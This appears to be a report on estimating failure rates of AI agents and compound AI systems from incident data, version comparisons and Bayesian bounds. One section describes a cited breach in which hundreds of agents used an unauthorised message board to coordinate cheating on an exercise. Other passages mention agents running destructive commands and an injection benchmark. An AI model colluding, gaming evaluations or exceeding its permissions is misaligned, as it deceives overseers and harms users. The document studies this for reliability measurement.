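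Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies. They included an incident only if it affected users or alerted an on-call engineer, and only if its root cause was documented. The sample therefore excludes failures that nobody managed to explain.

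Paul and Nandy recorded how people detected each incident and how long that took. About half of the incidents were silent failures, in which the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing its automatic checks. People took 4.2 days on average to notice these, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. In one case, a company changed the model that indexed its documents but not the model that processed users' queries. The system answered from irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained.

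None of the four collections provides data on how much each system was used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Their published descriptions also don't mention a standard field for the system's version, although individual news articles and bug reports may include it.

A failure also has to pass several stages before it appears in a public database. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it, and report it; then the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half the failures got through each stage, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Raising the proportion at one stage from 50% to 75% would increase the number of entries by half.

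These stages filter out some failures much more than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can become news within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never make the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' financial disclosures, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A company could therefore appear in more reports just by becoming better known.

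### Useful for causes, but not for rates

Pan and colleagues conclude that incident narratives can support a list of causes but not an estimate of failure rates. Kumar and colleagues say the same of their own registry, where the share of records involving actual harm depends on which sources are included. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336, none of them involving actual harm. Excluding that website would raise the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%.

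Actual harm occurred in 54% of the registry's records for fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those for assistants. These percentages depend heavily on how people found the cases. Most of the assistant records came from researchers looking for weaknesses, while the records for autonomous agents included many more failures in actual use. A company therefore cannot use the percentages to estimate how much risk it would add by giving an agent more freedom.

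The narratives are more useful for deciding what to test. For example, the registry contains 92 failures that happened without an attacker, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing material nobody had asked for. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a standard security test for agents in which all 1,054 cases involve an attacker who plants instructions in the material an agent reads. An agent could pass every case and still delete a customer's files by mistake.

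#### Trying to recover a rate

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested whether media reports can substitute for a complete record by comparing self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies must file in California. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database had at most four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions in a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and at most 0.20 after allowing for reporting delays.

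Small counts explain some of this. Suppose companies have eight collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and a database records a random 8% of them. Random sampling alone would limit the correlation between the two monthly counts to about 0.46. The observed correlation is much lower, which suggests that the database is not a random sample. The database also covers incidents outside California.

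The study then used both records to place each month in a phase, such as rapid expansion or a stable level of harm. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, when chance alone would produce about 10%. Statisticians measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.06

Media reports were therefore a very poor substitute for the mandatory record in one of the few areas where anyone can check.

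Deepfakes have no mandatory record, so the study used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub as a measure of exposure. It counted the stars users had given each project, giving older stars less weight. But stars don't show how often people use the software, or whether they use it for fraud or filmmaking.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, compared an index of incidents with an index of use. It combined the AI Incident Database with other sources, including disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that incidents had fallen relative to use. The comparison uses only three yearly values. According to the study, a growing share of incidents probably goes unreported as AI becomes routine, which would make reported incidents fall relative to use even if reliability had not improved.

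Reports of deliberate attacks are even harder to interpret, because attackers do not disclose how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. If attackers make ten times as many attempts and each is half as likely to succeed, reports may rise fivefold even though the defences have improved.

### One breach or 700 failures?

Even a company that detects every failure has to decide how to count them when several agents fail together, as in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

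The agents' failures were not independent. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents were meant to work separately but used the board to coordinate attempts to cheat in the exercise. Within four hours, they had found a cheat that worked on every task in the exercise. Once one agent had shared a method, others could use it without having to discover it themselves.

A hypothetical comparison that includes a breach of this size shows how much the counting method matters. Suppose an old version has 20 incidents in a million tasks, 19 involving one agent each and one involving 700. The new version has 12 incidents in a million tasks, each involving one agent.

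| What the company counts | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 12 | −40% |
| Agents involved | 719 | 12 | −98% |

If the breach had instead been one of the new version's 12 incidents, the count of agents would have risen from 20 to 711. The new version would look about 36 times worse despite having fewer incidents.

Treating the 719 agents as independent failures would also make the comparison look far more certain than it is. The resulting overdispersion, or extra variation in the counts, is much larger than in the road tests. If separate incidents follow a Poisson process and sᵢ is the number of agents in incident i, we can estimate the factor by which the variance exceeds the Poisson value as

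φ = Σsᵢ² / Σsᵢ

For the old version, this is 490,019/719, or about 680. Dividing the 719 failures by 680 gives about 1, so together they provide about as much information about the rate of agent failures as one independent failure.

One breach could appear as one incident, several or 700, depending on the counting method. The Agent Incident Registry uses one record per attack campaign, whatever its size. The OECD's monitor could split the breach into several incidents, because METR published its report six weeks after the attack. To find out how often a system breaks out of its limits, the company should count incidents rather than agents, because each breakout may have a single cause. To estimate the damage a breakout does, it also needs to know how many agents took part.

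### What companies have to report

Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the reporting laws as of May 2026 and found them narrow and inconsistent. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models considered to pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. The Act has a similar requirement for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to report to national authorities. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. No EU body is required to combine or publish the reports.

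The EU reports could still be good evidence of what caused incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which would require companies to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause. The Act and the code also require companies to monitor their systems after release, but neither specifies how to analyse the data.

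California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a handful of developers to report incidents involving catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control, but it does not require the reports to be made public. New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until January 2027. Such reports may help a regulator respond to an emergency, but they are unlikely to show a trend. A drop from two reported incidents one year to one the next would not show that a developer's systems had become safer.

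As Mengesha and colleagues describe them, none of these AI laws requires companies to report exposure along with incidents. The clearest exception is in road safety, where California's rules for self-driving cars require companies to report both collisions and mileage, so analysts can calculate a collision rate. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, separately requires crash reports for self-driving cars and some driver-assistance systems.

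AI agents have no equivalent of the mileage report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) found no standard for reporting their security incidents. A regulator that wanted to calculate incident rates could ask each company for a count of incidents and the number of agent tasks or tool calls for each version. It wouldn't need the text of users' conversations.

### A record that would be enough

For a fair comparison, a company has to decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results. Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the group at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period. For an agent that issues refunds, the question could be "Among refund requests that the agent handles, how many result in a payment to the wrong customer each month?" This wording defines both what counts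 as a failure and what counts as exposure.

The company's record would need the following information.

| Information | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition, fixed in advance | Payment to the wrong customer | The team may exclude awkward cases afterwards |
| Severity | £40, recovered the same day | Fewer failures may hide more serious ones |
| Exposure | 1 million refund requests | A drop in use looks like reliability growth |
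| Version | Exact model, prompt, filters and tools | Failures count against the wrong version |
| Date and content of each change | 3 April: lower refund limit | Nobody can connect a fall to a repair |
| Detection method | Customer complaint | Better detection looks like worse reliability |

The company should also link failures with a common cause, so that an analyst can count either the incidents or the agents involved.

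Pan and colleagues want the log to include the information an agent retrieved, the tools it used and any human intervention. These details help engineers find causes, but the basic comparison doesn't require them. A small company could start with a spreadsheet of failures and a reliable daily count of tasks for each version.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends also logging near misses, which are failures that someone catches before they do harm. Suppose the refund agent chooses the wrong customer 200 times and staff stop 190 of the payments. If the next version makes 100 such errors and staff stop 85, harmful payments rise from 10 to 15. The model has improved but the checks have become less effective, and a log of only the harmful payments would not show the model's improvement.

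### Comparing two versions

Suppose the company has such a record, with 20 incidents in a million tasks under the old version and 12 in a million under the new one, a 40% fall. If the two versions were equally reliable and the incidents independent, each of the 32 incidents would have been equally likely to happen under either version, like heads or tails in a coin toss.

If reliability had not changed, the chance of 12 or fewer incidents under the new version would be about 11%. A split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 22% of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.2). The usual 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 71% fall to a 23% rise. The result slightly favours the new version but is compatible with no improvement.

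The same test works when the versions have different exposures, E₁ and E₂. If the versions are equally reliable, the chance that any given incident belongs to the new version is

E₂ / (E₁ + E₂)

If the new version had handled only half a million tasks, for example, this chance would be one in three, and its 12 incidents would mean a rate of 24 per million, slightly higher than the old version's 20.

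Before releasing an update, the company can estimate how many incidents it will need to detect an improvement. Let r be the new failure rate divided by the old one. With equal exposure, an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n₁ = 7.85 · (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

incidents under the old version. The table applies this formula to an old rate of 20 incidents per million tasks.

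| Real fall in the failure rate | Incidents, old version | Incidents, new version | Tasks with each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 355 | 284 | 18 million |
| 40% | 80 | 48 | 4 million |
| 60% | 33 | 13 | 1.6 million |

The company with 20 incidents therefore has about a quarter of the number it needs to reliably detect a 40% fall in the incident rate. If the update did cause a fall that large, a comparison of this size would detect it less than a third of the time, so failing to find a significant improvement is weak evidence that the update didn't work.

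If incidents cluster, the company needs more of them. For example, if they always come in pairs with a common cause, φ is 2 and the number required doubles from 80 to 160. When clusters are as unequal as the one in the Hugging Face example, a single breach would dominate any estimate of φ, so it is better to count separate incidents than to apply this correction.

Public databases rarely contain enough incidents for even the simplest comparison. The AI Incident Database had only 75 self-driving car incidents for the whole industry between July 2014 and February 2025. An analyst comparing two versions of one company's software would have a small fraction of these, and no reliable way to tell which version was involved in each.

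A company that updates its system too often to compare individual versions could look for a trend across many versions, for example with the Laplace test, measuring use in tasks instead of hours. That would show whether incidents per task fell over the series of updates, but not which update helped.

### When detection changes

A better detection tool can hide an improvement in reliability. Suppose the old version has 50 failures per million tasks, and the company detects 40% of them, or 20. The company then installs a tool that detects 80% of failures and, at the same time, releases an update that halves the failure rate to 25. It still detects 20 failures per million tasks, so the update appears to have had no effect.

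A system can appear more reliable because fewer of its failures are detected. If the failure rate stays at 50 but the share detected falls from 40% to 24%, the number found drops from 20 to 12. This could happen if the company reduces its team of reviewers, or if an update makes the agent's errors more plausible. The statistical test compares only the incidents that the company found, so it cannot distinguish this drop from one caused by fewer failures.

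Detection delays have a similar effect. The silent failures that Paul and Nandy studied took an average of 4.2 days to detect. If delays follow an exponential distribution and use is steady, a company checking a new version after one week will have found only about 51% of that week's silent failures, compared with about 86% of a month's failures after a month. Comparing a week-old version with one whose failures have had months to emerge could therefore make the new version look almost twice as reliable even if nothing has improved. The company should allow the same detection time for both versions.

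If the company keeps its old logs, it can run the new detection tool on them and count both versions' failures in the same way. Otherwise, it can have people review a random sample of tasks from each version without telling them which version handled which task. Finding rare failures requires a very large sample, but the review can at least show whether more common errors have been escaping detection.

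A company can also estimate how many failures it has missed by comparing the results of two independent methods of detection. Suppose automatic checks find 12 failures and customers report 10, with 6 appearing on both lists. Customers reported half of the failures that the checks found, so their 10 reports probably represent about half of all failures, which puts the total at about 20. The two lists together contain 16 different failures, so the company has missed about 4. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease doctors have missed. The estimate will be too low if the checks and customers tend to find the same obvious failures.

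A company that can't estimate the share of failures it detects can still calculate how much that uncertainty matters. The measured ratio of two versions' failure rates equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the shares detected. If the company knows only that it detected between 30% and 60% of failures under each version, a measured fall of 40% could correspond to anything from a 70% fall to a 20% rise. These limits don't account for chance, and recording more incidents would not narrow them.

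### When users change

A change in the mix of tasks can produce the same figures as a repair, just as a change of routes could in the road tests. Suppose an agent fails on 5 of every million simple tasks and 50 of every million complex ones. If a third of its tasks are complex, it has 20 failures per million tasks overall. If the complex share falls to about 16%, the rate drops to 12 even though the agent hasn't changed. This is the same drop as in the comparison of the two versions.

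Changes in how people use a system can also hide an improvement. Suppose an update reduces both failure rates by 40%, to 3 per million for simple tasks and 30 per million for complex ones. In response, users give the agent more difficult work, and complex tasks rise to 63% of the total. The overall rate is still 20 per million, so a company that looks only at that figure might withdraw a successful update.

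Comparing the two versions separately on simple and complex tasks would avoid both mistakes, provided the categories keep the same meaning. But users may start giving the agent longer or less familiar tasks within each category. They may also get better at spotting its errors, or come to rely on it so much that they stop checking. Randomly assigning each task to one of the two versions over the same period deals with most of these changes.

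## What failure rate can be claimed for the version now in service?

Developers can usually claim only an upper limit on the failure rate of the version now in service, based on how much use that version has had. To claim a lower figure, they need an assumption that connects the version to earlier versions or to other evidence. Growth models assume that the past trend has continued, but the latest update may have broken it.

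### The latest change

Zhao and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, although their recalibrated models had forecast Waymo's disengagements reasonably well. They wrote that accurate past forecasts "cannot give high confidence in the one prediction that matters", the prediction for the system after its latest change.

Suppose a growth model forecasts 1 failure per million tasks for a new version, but the update has raised the rate to 10 per million. If the service handles 10,000 tasks a day, the first failure will take ten days to arrive on average. Until then, the record will match the forecast. The Littlewood-Verrall estimate of the failure rate would even fall during those days, because the model counts time without failures as evidence of a good repair. If the first failure comes at task 100,000, an analyst who trusts the forecast could attribute it to chance, since a failure that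 early had a 10% chance at the forecast rate. Only a second failure, around day 20, would make the forecast look clearly wrong.

The problem is worse when an update retrains the whole model, because that can change the outcome of any task. If a programmer instead changes a function that runs in 2% of tasks and shares no data with the rest of the program, the other 98% of tasks will turn out as before, and old tests of them are still good evidence.

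A trend could support a safety claim if every update were known to be an improvement. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) write that no one has yet invented a sound argument that every update is an improvement, and that such an argument may be infeasible. They suggest that restrictions on training, simulator tests and regression test libraries might help to build one.

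### What a clean record allows

Without a trend to rely on, the developers can still use the current version's own record. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tasks is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

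p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the limit is therefore 1 failure per 1,000 tasks. Likewise, after T hours without a failure, the limit is 3/T failures per hour. One failure in n tasks raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

If the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of a record this long with no failures would be at most 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. The limit is also not an estimate of the rate, which could be a thousand times smaller.

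The calculation also assumes that the tasks represent actual use and that someone would have noticed a failure. If the company detects only 40% of failures, 3,000 clean tasks count as 1,200, and the limit rises to 1 in 400. Repeated tasks also add little evidence. If the 3,000 tasks are 300 requests run ten times each, and a request always gives the same result, the limit is about 1 in 100.

### Carrying evidence across an update

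An update resets n to zero. Suppose a service handles 50,000 tasks a week, its developers release a new version every Monday, and they find no failures in a year. By each Sunday night, they can claim a failure rate below 60 per million tasks for the version in service, but they have no direct evidence about the version that replaces it the next morning.

They might prefer to divide 3 by the year's 2.6 million tasks, which gives about 1.2 failures per million. But this limits only the average failure rate across the 52 versions. A year without failures would be just as likely if the first 51 versions had a failure rate of zero and the last had a rate of 60 per million tasks as it would be if all 52 had the average rate.

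To count the old tasks, the developers have to assume a limit on how much worse the new version can be. Suppose its failure rate, p, is at most r times the old one. The old rate is then at least p/r, and the chance of a clean record under both versions is at most about

e^(−p(n₂ + n₁/r))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks with the old and new versions. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of 3/(n₂ + n₁/r), so each old task counts as 1/r of a new one. The table shows the result for a million clean tasks with the old version and 50,000 with the new one.

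| Assumption about the new version | Value of each old task | 95% upper limit, failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| At most ten times worse | 0.1 | 20 |
| At most twice as bad | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| No worse | 1 | 2.9 |

The assumption changes the limit by a factor of 21, so it needs its own evidence. Regression tests can show that the new version still handles particular cases, but retraining can add failures that nobody thought to test for, as it has in past updates.

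A history of good updates gives only limited assurance about the next one. If none of the last 20 updates made the system worse, the exact version of the 3/n calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 14% on the share of harmful updates. Applying that limit to the next update assumes that it is like the previous ones, which is doubtful when the company is replacing the whole model.

### Rates too low to test

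For some systems, even decades of failure-free use of one version would not be enough to demonstrate the required reliability. Engineers have traditionally asked for a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for life-critical systems on missions of one to ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often near or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the discussions behind the 1993 paper began with requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

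By the 3/T rule, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 342 years, during which nobody could change the software.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because each fix creates a new version and a growth curve can reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ only by extrapolating far beyond any failures that could check it. The Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto examples were almost identical for the first 100 hours but differed by a factor of more than 1,000 by hour 1,000.

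Engineers could instead combine two less reliable systems, but the combined failure rate depends on how often both fail on the same demand. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and either one can prevent an accident, independent failures would coincide once in 100 million demands. But the demands that defeat one system may also be difficult for the other. If 1% of the first system's failures coincide with failures of the second, the combined rate is one in a million, 100 times worse. Finding out whether this happens requires about as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues likewise advise against multiplying components' reliabilities without evidence of independence. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

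In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". A busy AI service can build up operating experience much faster than an aircraft, but somebody has to judge whether each task succeeded. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 tasks requires 300,000 tasks without a failure. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 10,000 hours for a single version.

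### Adding prior confidence

Evidence from outside the test can reduce the exposure needed to support a claimed failure rate. In a Bayesian analysis, assessors start with a probability distribution over plausible failure rates, called the prior, and update it with the test results. When the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape, which assessors often choose because it makes the mathematics easy.

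Conservative Bayesian inference avoids that choice. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the developers have met their safety target. The calculation then gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with that belief.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to deaths per mile driven by self-driving cars. Let p be the rate that the company wants to claim, ε the stricter rate that its engineers aimed for, and θ the prior confidence that they achieved it. After a clean test, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Cars at ε are the most dangerous that still meet the target, so a clean record favours them least. Cars just above p are unacceptable but the hardest to tell from acceptable ones. After n clean miles, the odds that the rate is acceptable are at least

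θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

miles. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ for a car that matches them. Zhao and colleagues assume that the engineers aimed to be a hundred times safer.

| Method | Odds before testing | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
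| Classical limit | Not used | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 1 to 9 | 476 million |

If the prior confidence θ is strong (90%), the test must raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2. If it is weak (10%), the test must raise them by a factor of 171. Prior confidence of about 50% requires roughly the same mileage as the classical method, and 95% requires no driving. The choice of θ, made before the test begins, therefore determines much of the result.

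#### Where the confidence comes from

The confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues would base θ on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use. Successful simulations could raise θ.

A regulator or an insurer can accept the mathematics and still reject the 90%. Few learned systems have been in use long enough to establish that historical share, and the company making the claim benefits from a high figure. A sceptic who starts from 10% would require nearly seven times as many miles. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to justify sufficiently strong prior beliefs.

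They also consider it legitimate for an assessor to use a growth model's forecast as the prior confidence and then test the current version. The failure data would have to describe hazardous events and exclude the unnecessary takeovers that inflate disengagement counts. The forecasts would also have to be reliable at high levels of confidence, which researchers have rarely checked. To verify that "99% confident" forecasts are wrong no more than 1% of the time, an analyst would need about 300 of them without an error.

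#### When the prior turns out wrong

Strong prior confidence can also increase the miles needed. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that wants to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths in testing. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles. The conservative one, with 90% prior confidence that the car meets a much stricter target, requires about 79 billion. A car that met that target would cause an average of about half a death in 5 billion miles, so 43 deaths are very hard to reconcile with the prior belief.

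The method cannot support a claim of a failure rate below ε, however many failure-free miles accumulate, because the assessor's stated beliefs do not distinguish between rates below ε.

#### Updating the car

Zhao and colleagues extend the calculation to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million failure-free miles it needed, and an assessor has confidence φ that the new version is no worse.

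| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With a 1% doubt, the new version needs more than a quarter of the original test miles. With a 20% doubt, it needs more miles than the old version did, even though the assessor also has the old evidence. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the safety target, but has only a comparison with the old version to support the new one.

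More failure-free miles with the old version can eventually weaken the claim for the new one. A very long failure-free record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, so the new version could be worse and still run for a long time without failing. In the worst case, the calculation assigns all the doubt about the new version to a failure rate just high enough to miss the requirement.

### A bound from the number of faults

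Another way to bound the failure rate, without relying on a fitted curve, is to count faults. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield derived a worst-case bound for a program that starts with N faults, assuming that programmers remove each fault perfectly after it first causes a failure and that the operational profile stays the same.

Consider a fault that causes failures at rate λ. The chance that it has not yet appeared after exposure T is e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure intensity is

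λe^(−λT)

A frequent fault contributes little because programmers have almost certainly removed it. A very rare one also contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. Setting the derivative, (1 − λT)e^(−λT), to zero shows that the worst rate is λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT). All N faults together can therefore contribute no more than

N/(eT)

where e is about 2.718. A program that began with 100 faults has an expected failure intensity of at most 0.37 per hour after 100 hours and 0.037 after 1,000. The Goel-Okumoto example with a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour reaches the bound exactly at hour 100, because all its faults then have the worst possible rate. By hour 1,000, its predicted intensity is hundreds of times below the bound.

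The bound holds however unequal the faults are, so it avoids the main weakness of the equal-fault models. But it limits only the expected intensity, and an individual program's intensity can be higher. The analyst also needs a value for N, perhaps estimated from the number of faults per thousand lines in similar programs.

A learned model has no comparable count of faults. N might be 10 or 10,000 depending on how finely an analyst divides the plate reader's errors, and that choice changes the bound by a factor of a thousand. Retraining also violates the assumption that a repair removes one fault and leaves the others unchanged. In a system with a learned model, the bound is usable only for the parts with countable defects, such as a set of fixed rules.

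### Bayesian estimates for language models

Researchers have recently applied Bayesian methods to language models, where failures are much more common. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. In the simplest case, all success rates are equally plausible beforehand and the model has completed N tasks without failing. The probability that it will also complete the next m is

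(N + 1) / (N + 1 + m)

After 1,000 clean tasks, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only about 50%.

Their full method divides a model's use into domains, such as coding and reading, and then into narrower kinds of task. Results on one kind of coding task inform the estimate for another, but not the estimate for reading. The method then weights the estimates by the operational profile. Two earlier statistical approaches that they review treated the test questions as representative of use.

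The assessor can also give the prior as a range, which produces a lower and an upper estimate instead of a single figure. For example, the assessor might expect a success rate of 80% to 90% and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. This method is less cautious than conservative Bayesian inference because it covers only priors of one chosen mathematical form.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using public test questions in place of real use. GPT-4o mini, for instance, got 44% and 49% right on two sets of coding tasks and 89% and 82% on two sets of reading questions. If we average the two sets in each domain, a user whose tasks are 80% coding and 20% reading would see the model fail on about 46% of them, and a user with the reverse mix would see it fail on about 22%, so no single failure rate would be right for both.

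These rates are far higher than those in the car example, so a few hundred questions are enough to estimate them. The method assumes that tasks are independent, and the experiments started each one with an empty conversation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that this assumption fails for agents whose memory or tools connect one task to the next. If an agent saves a wrong customer number, for example, it may fail on every later task for that customer. The estimates also apply to the version tested, so an update raises the same questions as before.

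### Choosing a likelihood category

Many risk assessments use a likelihood category instead of a rate. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, has five levels for hazards that can occur, and an appendix gives example probabilities over the life of an item. For comparison, the last column below uses the 3/n rule to show how many lifetimes of use without the event would be needed to rule out every more likely category with 95% confidence.

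| Level | Example probability over the item's life | Clean lifetimes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | None |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| Remote | 0.0001% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Improbable | Below 0.0001% | About 3 million |

One lifetime without a failure cannot rule out even "frequent". It is also unclear what counts as a lifetime for a system that changes every week. A failure-free week of 50,000 tasks is one lifetime if the item is the weekly version, but only 1/52 of a lifetime if the item is the whole year of service. A rating of "remote" therefore means very little unless the assessor states the amount of use it covers.

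The standard treats software separately, stating that a software function's probability of failure is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Assessors instead combine the severity of a possible accident with the software's degree of control. Software that controls dangerous equipment without any chance for a person to intervene gets the most demanding analysis and testing, while software with no effect on safety needs none. Engineers can use the result to decide how carefully to work, but not to estimate how often the software will fail.

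This approach suits a learned model that changes often, because it is easier to establish how much control the model has than how often it fails. A company can see whether its agent can issue refunds alone or must ask staff first. If the company removes the need to ask, the required level of scrutiny goes up even if no refund has ever gone wrong.

Other guidance gives testing a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its most demanding safety level. The standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are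 therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. A company with a fixed version and millions of well-checked tasks should use that evidence, even if its risk form covers only severity and control.

### Failures that nobody has seen

A fall in total failures gives no information by itself about the rate of a kind of failure that has not yet happened. Suppose an agent's only recorded failures are wrong refunds, which fall from 20 to 12 in a million tasks after an update. The assessor is more worried that the agent might delete the customer database, which it has never done. With no deletions in a million tasks, the 95% upper limit on the deletion rate is 3 per million for each version, and it would be the same if refund errors had doubled. The update could have raised the deletion rate from zero to 2 per million, and a million tasks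 would still most likely produce few deletions or none.

Fewer refund errors would be evidence about deletions only if the two had a common cause. For example, if both came from the agent misreading customer numbers, fixing that step could reduce both. But if deletions would come from the agent taking drastic action when a task is blocked, better refund decisions might not affect them.

An analyst can use the Good-Turing estimate to account for kinds of failure that nobody has thought to name. This standard method estimates how much of a population remains unseen, here by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the total number of tasks. If 4 of the new version's 12 incidents were each the only one of their kind, new kinds of failure should appear about 4 times per million tasks. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides failures into kinds, and it does not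 measure how serious the new ones will be.

### What to write on the form

When one version has been in service for a known number of tasks and the company has a good way to detect failures, the assessor can state an upper limit on the failure rate. An entry for the refund agent might read: "Database deletion: fewer than 3 per million requests, 95% confidence; no deletions in 1 million requests; version of 3 April." At 2 million requests a year, this limit allows a rate of up to six deletions a year, so it does not justify a low likelihood category. The entry should expire at the next update unless someone states and defends an assumption for applying it to the new version.

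A range is better when the answer depends on an assumption that reasonable people dispute. After 50,000 tasks without a failure on the new version and a million on the old one, the assessor could report upper limits of 2.9 and 60 failures per million tasks, and explain that the lower one holds only if the update did not raise the failure rate. A manager can then see whether the decision depends on that assumption, which it does not if 60 per million is acceptable.

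If the company has no record of exposure, or doesn't know how many failures it misses, the assessor should not state a failure rate. Incident reports can still show that the failure is possible and how much harm it could do. The company can then limit the damage without knowing the rate, for instance by removing the agent's permission to delete records.
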